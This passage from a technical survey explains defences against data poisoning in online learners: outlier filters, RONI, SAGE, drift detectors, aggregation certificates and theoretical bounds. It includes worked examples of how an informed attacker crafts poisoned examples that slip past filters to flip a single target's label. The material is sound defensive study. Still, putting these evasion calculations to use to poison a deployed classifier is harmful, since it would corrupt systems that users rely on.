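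None of these tests measured whether the weight defences protect a single untriggered target. Wu and colleagues point out that some adaptation methods avoid the batch problem by adapting to each input separately, so one user's input cannot change the prediction for another's. These methods are usually less accurate, because a single image gives little information about how conditions have changed.

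## Filtering, monitoring and delaying updates

The owner of an online learner can try to stop a poisoning attack before an example enters training, while the model updates, or after the update, by checking the new version and undoing the update if necessary. Each defence relies on a signal, and an attacker who knows the signal can often avoid producing it. Most published tests of these defences measure overall accuracy, and those that target a single input train the model only once.

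### Rejecting unusual examples

An outlier filter discards training examples that differ too much from the rest. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested three such filters on a logistic regression model that updates after every example:

- The norm filter rejects an example if its feature vector is too long.
- The centroid filter rejects an example if it lies too far from the mean of its labelled class.
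- The slab filter also compares an example with its class mean, but only along the line that joins the two class means. With means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, it rejects $(x,y)$ if $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)|$ exceeds a threshold.

The class means came from clean data that the attacker could not change. The attacker knew the filter and could add examples to the stream, but tried to steer the learner toward a chosen model rather than make it misclassify one particular input. In the experiments with a single final model, the chosen model was the clean one with the sign of every weight reversed.

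Training on $(x,y)$ adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights, so an attacker can only move the model in directions that the accepted examples provide. In what the paper calls the easy regime, the filter accepts examples of arbitrarily small norm for which $yx$ points from the current model towards the attacker's chosen model. Each injection then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the attacker reaches the chosen model quickly. In the hard regime, all accepted values of $yx$ lie in a convex region that does not include this direction, and the attacker cannot reach the chosen model with any number of injections.

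An intermediate case between these two is a filter that accepts examples in the direction the attacker needs but rejects small ones. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5, the attacker wants it to be 1, and the learning rate is 1. One example of size 1.63 is enough. If the filter accepts only examples of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8 of them, and at size 20 at least 551, because the model already assigns such large examples a probability near 1, so each one barely changes the weight. If the filter accepts only size 2.5, the first update overshoots to 1.06 and the attacker can never reach 1 exactly, though overshooting would not matter to an attacker who only wanted to change one label.

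The norm filter is always in the easy regime. The other two can be in the hard regime if their thresholds are strict enough. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested all three on tumour records, film reviews and two image datasets, with 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream. The slab filter stayed in the hard regime even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

In a fully online test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions, and the measure was the number of errors on clean examples along the way. The slab filter again did best. Errors were usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, since stricter filters rejected too much clean data and slowed learning. On the tumour records, clean examples quickly repaired the damage, while on the film reviews a weak filter let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

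Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that this difference can be extreme. With one feature and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features, each clean example may help the model learn only one weight, while a poisoned example can damage 1,000. In their construction, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

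They left attacks on a specific item to future work. A filter in the hard regime can still leave one item vulnerable to attack. Suppose the class means are $(1,0)$ for legitimate items and $(-1,0)$ for spam, and the slab filter accepts legitimate examples whose first feature is between 0.5 and 1.5, and spam whose first feature is between −1.5 and −0.5. Every accepted example raises the first weight, so no attacker can reverse it, but the slab doesn't limit the second feature.

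Suppose the weights are $(0.5,\,0)$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the target is a legitimate item at $(1,1)$, which scores 0.5. The attacker injects copies of $(0.5,\,-2)$ labeled "legitimate", which is the correct label if the first feature determines the class. The injected example's overlap with the target is −1.5, so each copy lowers the target's score, which reaches −0.02 after 13 copies. The same updates raise the first weight to 0.67, so the model becomes more confident about a typical legitimate item. A centroid filter with a radius below about 0.71 would stop this attack, because no example it accepted could lower the target's score. With hundreds of features, however, a radius that small might reject most honest data.

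An informed attacker can also reduce overall accuracy with poisoned data that the filters accept. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang set their filters to discard 5% of each class. With 1% poisoned data, the error rate on a spam dataset still rose from 3% to 13%, but the same attack had little effect on handwritten digits. They trained the model once rather than updating it as new data arrived.

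### Measuring the harm each email does

Instead of asking whether an email looks unusual, the owner can measure what happens when the filter trains on it. Nelson and colleagues call this defence Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each candidate email, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
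3. Compare the two filters' errors on the validation emails.
4. Do this for five draws, average the difference, and reject the candidate if it does significant harm.

Because the training set is tiny, one email can noticeably change a word's score. If a word occurs in one of ten legitimate training emails and in no spam, its SpamBayes score is 0.25. Adding one spam email that contains the word raises the score to 0.48, which is close enough to neutral that the filter ignores the word.

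Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 times on each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. It caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. RONI requires ten small training runs per candidate email, which takes little compute for a filter that counts words but would take a lot for a neural network.

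RONI could not tell the focused attack's emails from ordinary spam, because the attack harms a future message that is not in the validation set. Including earlier emails from the same sender would hardly help. Suppose 20 of the 2,500 legitimate emails in the pool come from the rival firm, and 25 of the 50 validation emails are legitimate. The validation set would then contain an average of 0.2 emails from the rival. Even if training on the candidate email made the filter misclassify all of them, that would add an average of only 0.2 errors, far fewer than the 4.4 that ordinary spam can cause. A larger validation set would make the measurement less noisy, but the rival's emails would still be under 1% of its legitimate mail.

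### Comparing examples with their neighbours

In clean-label attacks on neural networks, by contrast, a poisoned image's features lie among those of another class, as with the picture labelled "dog" among the fish in the earlier two-dimensional example. The Deep k-NN defence finds each image's nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if their most common label differs from its own. An informed attacker could place several poisoned images close together so that each has neighbours with the same label. To counter this, the defence uses a large number of neighbours.

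Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a few examples that an expert has already verified as clean or poisoned. A separately trained network converts images into features, and the defence measures the similarity $s_j$ between a new image and each verified example $j$. With $g_j=1$ for verified poison and $g_j=0$ for clean examples, the new image's poison score is

$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

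The defence removes images that score 0.5 or more. The default set of 22 verified images contains two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. Suppose $\tau=10$, and a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones. Its score is 0.85, so the defence removes it. If the attacker can lower its similarity to the poisoned examples to 0.7, the score drops to 0.42 and the defence keeps the image.

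Han and colleagues tested the defence against three attacks on single, unmodified images. They ran 20 trials per setting, and in each trial the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the attack success rates with a pixel limit of 16. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from those of the others, Meta-Sift removes the 1,000 images it ranks as least likely to be clean, and Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images so that the model can fit only the poison.

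| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% | 769–897 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 0% | 10% | 225–363 |
| EPIC | 0% | 15% | 5% | 9,190–20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1,000 |
| Confusion Training | 5% | 70% | 15% | Not reported |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, but between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean. On TinyImageNet, it found only about half of the poisoned images but still cut the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, each success changes the measured rate by five percentage points, and the true rate could be above 10% even if the measured rate is 0%.

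The figures in the gradient matching column probably overstate how well all the defences work. With a pixel limit of 8, Deep k-NN removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisoned, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and overall accuracy fell by five points. Removing 0.4% of the data can hardly explain either change. The defended networks may have been trained with a different recipe from the undefended ones, and the recipe strongly affects this attack. A comparison with networks that lost the same number of random images would settle whether the filtering caused the changes.

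SAGE takes about four minutes to check 50,000 images, so most of the work is in verification. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who makes no mistakes has to examine 200 on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison. At that rate, finding two would take more than 1,400 images on average. The defence therefore suits an owner who has already discovered part of an attack and wants to find the rest, although a successful attack on one item may never be discovered. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, though this might weaken the attack. They did not test this, and they trained each network on a fixed dataset.

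### Limiting influence during the update

A defence can also accept an example but limit what the model learns from it. The influence of an example is the change it causes in the model's loss on other items. For one gradient step, this is approximately the product of gradients described in the section on updates. *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (2021) proposes a defence for online learners that combines influence with outlier filtering. The abstract of patent document *EP 3961520 A1* (Global Patent Index) describes such a procedure, which filters out some of the suspicious examples, calculates the influence of the data points and reduces it according to a preset threshold. The model then trains on the adjusted data.

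The proposal aims to limit damage to the model as a whole. Like RONI, it can miss an attack on one item, because harm to one item barely changes an average over many. The owner could instead check each training example's largest influence on any single item, but ordinary examples also affect some items strongly, so false alarms would increase.

A smaller learning rate limits the influence of every example. In the worked example where ten injections flipped the target, halving the rate would roughly double the number needed, but the model would also learn half as much from each honest example. Hu and Duan's check is more selective. It discards a task when consecutive updates differ suspiciously, though an attacker who knows about the check can try to spread the change over many updates.

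### Adjusting the thresholds afterwards

Nelson and colleagues also tried to repair the filter after training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate email, so spam may still score higher even when the usual thresholds no longer separate the two. Their dynamic-threshold defence trains the filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and sets new thresholds from those scores.

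For any threshold $t$, they count the spam emails that score below it and the legitimate emails that score above it. They place the boundary between "ham" and "unsure" where spam makes up 5% of these misplaced emails, and the boundary between "unsure" and "spam" where it makes up 95%. A second version uses 10% and 90%.

With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate email as spam under the dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up 1% of the inbox, so users would have to sort nearly all their spam by hand. The defence also withholds half the mail from training.

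The thresholds were tested only against dictionary attacks and are unlikely to stop a focused one. A focused attack raises one message's score relative to the others, and the new thresholds depend on those other messages, so they would barely change.

### Source limits, delays, tests and rollback

An owner can also restrict who contributes data, wait before using it, test each new version of the model and keep old ones. The estimates below illustrate these precautions using formulas from earlier sections and are not results of attack experiments.

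A source limit caps how much one sender or account can contribute. Suppose a spam filter counts each word at most once per sender, and a word has appeared in 20 legitimate emails from different senders. After 100 attack emails from one address, the word gets a spam score of 0.07, instead of 0.83 without the limit. An attacker with 100 addresses avoids the limit. The limit can also help the attacker if all 20 legitimate emails came from the rival's single address, because they then count as one and a single attack email makes the word neutral. The owner would do better to apply the limit only to unknown senders.

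An anomaly detector has the same problem. If each account may supply up to 1% of the traffic, 16 accounts can together supply more than the 15.2% that the WebDAV exploit required.

A delay holds new data back before the model trains on it. This gives users time to report suspicious messages, and it can defeat an attacker with a deadline. If a customer announces a tender three weeks before it closes, and the filter waits four weeks before training on new emails, poisoned emails sent after the announcement cannot affect the filter in time. An attacker who expects a tender could start earlier, and poisoning tied to a rare name would last until the tender. However, the delay also makes the filter learn about new kinds of spam four weeks late.

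A protected-item test checks whether each new version still classifies certain important items correctly. Unlike an accuracy test, it can detect an attack on one of these items directly. Take the legitimate email with ten informative words from the section on spam filters. If an update adds attack emails containing all ten words, the legitimate email's score changes as follows:

| Attack emails in the update | Score of the protected email | Label |
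|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Ham |
| 1 | 0.00 | Ham |
| 5 | 0.03 | Ham |
| 10 | 0.18 | Unsure |
| 100 | 0.99 | Spam |

The owner should test the whole update rather than each email separately, because a single attack email has no visible effect in a full-sized inbox. The test should also compare the updated model's score with the original model's. If it compares each version only with the previous one, an attacker can spread the emails over many updates and keep each change small.

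The owner rarely has next week's bid to test, but an old email from the same supplier may work instead. In the earlier table, attacking five words out of ten was enough to make the filter unsure, so an old email that shares about half of its informative words with the attack should reveal the attack. An attacker who knows which emails are protected can choose a different target or use words that those emails lack. The owner also has no old emails to test from a new supplier. For image classifiers, the owner could use the vulnerability measures of Xu and colleagues to choose protected items.

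Rollback restores an earlier version of the model after it fails a test, or after a warning sign such as the rise in false alarms that Kloft and Laskov use to stop learning. This removes the effects of all poison added since that version was saved, but also everything the model has since learned from clean data. If the owner notices the attack late, the saved versions may already be poisoned.

With a counting filter such as SpamBayes, the owner can make a more precise repair by subtracting the attack emails from the counts, which leaves the filter as it would be if they had never arrived. A gradient-trained model doesn't allow this subtraction, so the owner has to go back to an old version and retrain it on the honest data received since. Both repairs correct only future classifications, so they don't help a customer who has already missed the bid.

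### Drift detectors and real change

An outlier filter treats unusual examples as suspect, but a malware classifier has to learn from them because new malware differs from old. To find them, the classifier's owner may use a drift detector, a model that picks out the files least like the training data. Analysts inspect these files and add them to the next training set, so anyone who can influence the detector can influence what the classifier learns.

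In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a classifier together with one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent. They added a trigger to harmless files, kept the correct labels, and retrained the classifier and detector on them. The attack succeeded if the classifier then accepted malware with the same trigger and the detector did not rank it among the 500 files that analysts would inspect. One month of data contained about 6,200 files in one dataset and 4,100 in the other.

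In the best case, 100 poisoned files achieved 100% success against the classifier alone, but adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful against the combination. Several of the detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short code and then reconstructs it. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files, the network has to give them different codes, and there is little room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moved files with the trigger further out, where they looked more unusual. In one setting, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. In some other settings, the distance did not increase.

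These were backdoor attacks, so the results do not show how well a detector protects one unmodified file. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every file added for retraining was poisoned, which leaves out the clean new files that would normally dilute the attack. An attacker who cannot alter the target also cannot make it look more ordinary. If the detector ranks the target among the most unusual files, an analyst will inspect it and correct the error, unless the attacker has also poisoned the detector.

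However, a drift detector can also let poison in. It makes unusual files more likely to enter the training set, whereas an outlier filter would reject the same files. An owner who uses both has to decide which to follow when they conflict.

A fixed filter can reject honest data when that data drifts. Suppose honest values are spread evenly within 0.5 of their mean, which starts at 0, and the filter accepts values between −1 and 1. If the honest mean drifts to 0.6, the filter rejects 10% of honest data. If it drifts to 1, the filter rejects half, and the accepted half has a mean of 0.75, so the model underestimates the drift even when it trains only on honest examples. Refitting the filter to recent data solves this problem but gives the attacker a way to shift the filter. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) makes the general point that an attacker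 can influence a filter fitted to poisoned data.

Filters have to recognise poison, unlike voting certificates, which limit how many votes any one example can change. When an attacker imitates a real trend, the data alone may not reveal the difference, so the owner needs evidence from elsewhere. For example, if a supplier's name suddenly starts appearing in spam, the customer can telephone the supplier.

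## What can be guaranteed for a single prediction

A certificate proves that a prediction will stay the same under any attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not prove that the prediction is correct. For example, a model that labels every email "legitimate" regardless of its training data has an unlimited certificate for each prediction, but it misclassifies all the spam. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least a given size.

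*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) contrasts certificates for individual predictions with earlier guarantees that bound only a model's average accuracy, including the one by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang.

### A vote among separately trained models

Deep partition aggregation (DPA) limits how many models any one example can reach. It works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups.
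2. The owner trains one model on each group, without using the others.
3. All $k$ models vote on a new item, and the most common label wins.

Adding or deleting an example changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 51 models vote on an email, 35 for "legitimate" and 16 for "spam". Nine corrupted examples can at worst make the vote 26 to 25, so the label stays "legitimate". Ten can make it 25 to 26 and change the label to "spam", if each reaches a different model and flips a vote for "legitimate".

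In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$. The prediction cannot change unless the attacker makes more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions and deletions. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if a tie would go to the other label and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different group. A certificate of nine therefore covers nine injected examples but only four edited ones.

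The certificate also applies to training data that may already contain poison. If the filter labels the rival's bid "spam" by 35 votes to 16, and the attacker injected fewer than ten of the training emails, the filter would have given it the same label without them.

The proof fails if one example can affect several groups. If the owner assigned examples to groups in rotation as they arrived, a single injected example would move every later one to a different group. The hash must therefore depend only on the example itself. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and sort each group before training. They also had to correct a published training recipe that normalised images with constants calculated from the whole training set, because one image could influence every model through those constants.

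They tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
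| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With $k$ models, no certificate can exceed $k/2$ changes, so larger certificates require more models. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes. Digits are easy enough to classify that the majority vote is still accurate with 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covers nine insertions in a training set of 50,000. Gradient matching altered 500 of those images, which counts as 1,000 changes because each alteration is a deletion and an insertion. The vote might still withstand an attack of that size, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

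Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 label changes and was 89.0% accurate. It would not protect against injected images, because these would influence the features that all the models share.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger alone does not fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan.

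There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the owner uses the most data-efficient learner. Data efficiency matters because it determines how many voters the owner can train. As a rough example, if a model needs 1,000 examples to be accurate, 50,000 examples can train only 50 voters, and an attacker needs to corrupt about 25 of them. A learner that needed only 100 examples would allow 500 voters.

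### Using up a certificate

Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes a fixed training set, but the hash can also assign each new example to a model as it arrives. The argument still holds if the models share nothing that an injection could change. For instance, if the learning rate falls as the number of examples grows, each model needs its own count, because with a shared count one injection would change the size of every later update in all 51 models.

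A shared sliding window causes a similar problem. An injected example pushes out the oldest one, which probably belongs to another group, so a single injection can change two votes. Giving each group its own window avoids this.

The growing total of injected examples is harder to deal with. With 51 models, a certificate can cover at most 25 injected examples, however much honest data arrives. An attacker who injects one example a day exceeds a certificate for nine examples on the tenth day and every possible certificate on the 26th. If the models never discard data, the proof must count a model's vote as lost once an injected example reaches it, even if honest data have since repaired the damage.

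If each model instead retrains from scratch on its own window, injected examples stop counting once they leave that window. The certificate then holds as long as the number of injected examples in the current windows stays within its limit, which an attacker who adds them slowly may never exceed. But a burst of 100 emails, as in the attack on the spam filter, would still exceed the limit for 51 models.

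### Limiting the attacker's time

An attacker can easily send another thousand emails but cannot make them arrive at a past date. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore limit when the attacker can act, but not how many examples the attacker can add or remove during that time. They assume that the attacker cannot choose an example's timestamp, which records when it became available. For email, the classifier's owner would use the time the server received the message, because a sender can falsify the date in the header.

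Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. Duration is the time between the first and last poisoned example. Both count the first and last periods in full.

The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model each period, for example each month, on data from the last $n$ months. The latest $k$ models then vote. If the attack has an earliness of $\tau$ months, it can affect only the newest $\tau$ models. If it has a duration of $\tau$ months, it can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ consecutive models, because each month's data help train $n$ models.

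Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a bid, with $n=1$. The four oldest vote "spam" and the other 20 vote "legitimate". If the attack began in the last seven months, the 17 older models favor "legitimate" 13 to 4. Even if the attacker turns all seven newer votes to "spam", "legitimate" still wins 13 to 11. With an earliness of nine months, the attacker could control nine votes, and "spam" could win 13 to 11.

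A seven-month attack at any time could also change at most seven votes, so the label would not change. But if each model trains on three months of data, the same attack can affect nine models and flip the label. Training each model on more months of data therefore weakens the guarantee for duration but not the one for earliness.

If a tender closes three weeks after its announcement, an attacker who starts on the day of the announcement can corrupt at most one monthly model, however many emails they send. A firm that expects the tender could get around this limit by sending a few emails each month until it had corrupted most of the voting models.

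Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines in 41 categories, which HuffPost published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. For each of the last 35 months, the models predicted the categories of new headlines after training only on earlier ones. Each model was a linear classifier that used features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

A single classifier trained on the latest month was correct 54.09% of the time. Using 24 voting models with $n=1$ reduced overall accuracy only slightly. A sizable share of the correct predictions had guarantees against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The duration figures are lower because the attacker can choose the most damaging months. Wang and Feizi calculated these guarantees from the votes of models trained on clean data, without running any attacks.

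Old models suit some categories better than others. For world news, a classifier trained on the latest month was correct 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest twelve months. For travel, training on the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. An owner who wants protection from a long attack has to let old models vote even on subjects that change quickly.

Temporal aggregation allows repeated updates and gives a guarantee for each individual item. But it trains each month's classifier from scratch, whereas many online learners start from the previous month's weights. For those learners, one poisoned month could affect every later model, so the duration guarantee fails. The earliness guarantee still holds, because the attack cannot affect a copy of the model saved before it began. The owner of any online learner could therefore save a copy each month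 and let the latest 24 vote. The earliness guarantee for this scheme follows from Wang and Feizi's proof, though they did not test the scheme. Whether the models are trained from scratch or updated, any features they share must be free of poison.

### The best error any learner can achieve

Learning theory gives limits that apply to every possible defence. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which the training examples and the target are drawn at random from the same distribution. The attacker sees the training examples and the target, and may rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, including their labels. The learner then trains on the altered set and labels the target.

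The attacker can tailor the poison to each target, but the theory measures the average error over all targets. Unlike a certificate, a low average therefore does not guarantee any particular prediction.

The results depend on the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of items that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line. They cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A linear classifier with a constant term and 10,000 features has a VC dimension of 10,001.

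Gao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the corrupted share shrinks to zero as the training set grows, every class learnable without an attack remains learnable. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke and colleagues studied the case where the share need not shrink. According to Chornomaz and colleagues, Hanneke and colleagues showed that if the class contains a rule with no errors, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\varepsilon$.

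An example shows where the product comes from. In an inbox of 10,000 emails, 20 suppliers send about five emails each, and only a supplier's own emails reveal whether it is legitimate. An attacker who can rewrite ten emails ($\varepsilon=0.1\%$) can replace all those from the target's supplier, forcing the learner to guess. These suppliers send 1% of all mail and a guess is wrong about half the time, so the learner misclassifies about 0.5% of all mail. With 40 such suppliers, it misclassifies about 1%.

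If no rule in the class is perfect, researchers compare the learner with the best rule in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the smallest achievable excess error is proportional to $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01\%$, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is about 3.2%, so targeted poisoning can do much more damage when there is no perfect rule.

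These rates show how the risk grows, but they give no useful percentage for a real filter. The explicit upper bound on the excess error is

$$36\sqrt{d\varepsilon}\;\log\frac{e}{d\varepsilon}$$

which is below 100% only if $d\varepsilon$ is less than about four in a million. For $d=10$, that means fewer than one corrupted example in about 2.3 million. The bounds also have to hold for the worst possible distribution, and actual data may be much easier to protect.

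### Why the learner needs randomness

Suppose users receive identical emails and label each one "spam" or "legitimate" at random, with equal probability. Even the best rule for predicting these labels is wrong half the time. If a learner predicts the majority of 10,000 such labels, an attacker who can rewrite 150 of them can make it wrong more than 99% of the time. This is because the number of "spam" labels is nearly always within 150 of 5,000, so the attacker can almost always make the majority the opposite of the target's label.

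Hanneke and colleagues showed that when the class may contain no perfect rule, an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 100% on some distribution. This is possible even when the poisoned share of the $n$ training examples is as small as a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The learner can prevent this by picking 67 of the 10,000 labels at random and following their majority. On average, the sample includes only one of the attacker's 150 changed labels, and one label rarely decides a vote of 67. The attack raises the error from 50% to about 60%.

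This protection fails if the attacker knows which 67 labels the learner will pick, because they can rewrite those. Chornomaz and colleagues solve this by having the learner calculate, from the whole training set, the probability $p$ that the random procedure would answer "spam". The learner then draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and answers "spam" if $r\le p$. In the example, the attacker can move $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.4 or 0.6. Even an attacker who knows $r$ can change the answer only if $r$ lies between the old and new values of $p$.

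They prove that any randomised learner can be converted in this way without weakening its guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker sees the random bits, provided that the data distribution and the target do not depend on them. If a filter's owner reused the same $r$ for every email, an attacker who knew $r$ could look for a target whose $p$ was close to it.

For a finite class of $m$ rules, the learner picks each rule $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the rule's error on the training set and $t=\sqrt{\log m/\varepsilon}$. Rewriting a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples changes each $L(h)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2t\varepsilon}$. With 100 rules and $\varepsilon=0.01\%$, that factor is about 1.04. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random part of the data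 to choose a finite set of representative rules. The analysis ignores computing time, so the method may be impractical for large models.

Collecting more data does not remove the risk if the attacker's share of the data stays the same. Chornomaz and colleagues show that, for every learner, some distribution lets the attacker force an excess error proportional to $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ at infinitely many training-set sizes. The limit that Kloft and Laskov derived for an anomaly detector also depends on the attacker's share.

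### Label changes in a particular dataset

Gupta and colleagues study how many labels must be flipped before some linear classifier fits every label and gives the target the attacker's label. The exact number is hard to find, so they calculate bounds on it. They prove that finding it is at least as hard as vertex cover, the classic problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them.

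The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving the problem exactly for each part and adding up the results. This works because any flips that let a classifier fit the whole set also let it fit each part. The upper bound comes from adding enough copies of the target, with the attacker's label, to outnumber the training examples, then training a classifier and counting how many of the original examples it gets wrong. If the attacker flips those examples' labels, this classifier fits everything.

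The table gives averages over test items for five of the 15 datasets used to test the method. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the target the attacker's label after training on the data with the flips from the upper bound.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
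| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Essays (BERT features) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 22% |
| Emo (BERT features) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |

The bounds are often too far apart to tell an owner whether a prediction is safe. The VC dimension probably explains why many of the lower bounds are so low. With 768 features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on up to 769 points. If the researchers split the essays into at least 20 parts, each part had fewer than 600 points, so it needed no flips. By the same reasoning, the lower bound for the Emo text dataset should be near zero, so the reported value of 560 is surprising. Repeated texts with conflicting labels could explain it, or the solver may not have found the true minimum.

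Even the exact number would not be a certificate for a trained classifier, because the definition requires a perfect fit. If every linear classifier gets at least 500 training examples wrong, the robustness is at least 500 for every target, yet flipping a single label might move a target near the boundary to the wrong side. Conversely, training may not find a classifier that gives the attacker's desired prediction even when one exists, as the 17% success rate on digits shows.

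### What a proof for a continually updated model needs

The theorems assume different kinds of training:

| Result | Training it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deep partition aggregation | One fixed set | The same label after a limited number of changes |
| Temporal aggregation | A new model each period | The same label after an attack with limited earliness or duration |
| Error rates under targeted poisoning | One random sample from an unchanging distribution | A limit on average error |
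| Robustness of linear classifiers | One fixed set that the classifier fits perfectly | A limit on the label flips needed |

For a model that keeps adjusting the same weights, a certificate would have to limit how much each injected example still affects the target after all later updates. The update rule provides such a limit for the logistic regression model from the section on updates. Suppose the learner rejects feature vectors longer than $B$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $c$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the initial weights are no longer than $B/c$, the gradients of the loss and the penalty are each at most $B$ long, so one injection moves the weights by at most $2\eta B$. If the learning rate is small enough, each later honest update multiplies the remaining difference between the weights with and without the injection by at most $1-\eta c$.

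With two features between −1 and 1, $\eta=0.1$ and $c=0.1$, one injection changes the score of the target $(1,1)$ by at most 0.4. If the target is legitimate and has a score of 0.8, one injected example therefore cannot flip it, no matter when that example arrives. After 69 updates on clean examples, the injection's effect on the score is at most 0.2. This bound is very conservative, since flipping the same target took ten injections in the earlier example.

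Neural networks have no comparable limit in general, because a small change in the weights can grow during later updates. Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack uses this to prepare the model so that a later batch does more damage than it otherwise would. Certifying a prediction from a continually updated neural network would require proving that such growth cannot happen or preventing it, for instance by restarting from saved weights.

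Injected examples can also change the honest data that arrive later. If users correct only the filter's mistakes, an injection that causes a new mistake also adds a new correction to the filter's training data. An anomaly detector stops training on honest points it has begun to flag, and a model that labels its own data may label later examples differently. The poisoned stream can then differ from the clean one in far more examples than the attacker injected. A certificate that counts only the injections would be invalid in these cases, so the proof must also bound how much the model's decisions can change its future training data.
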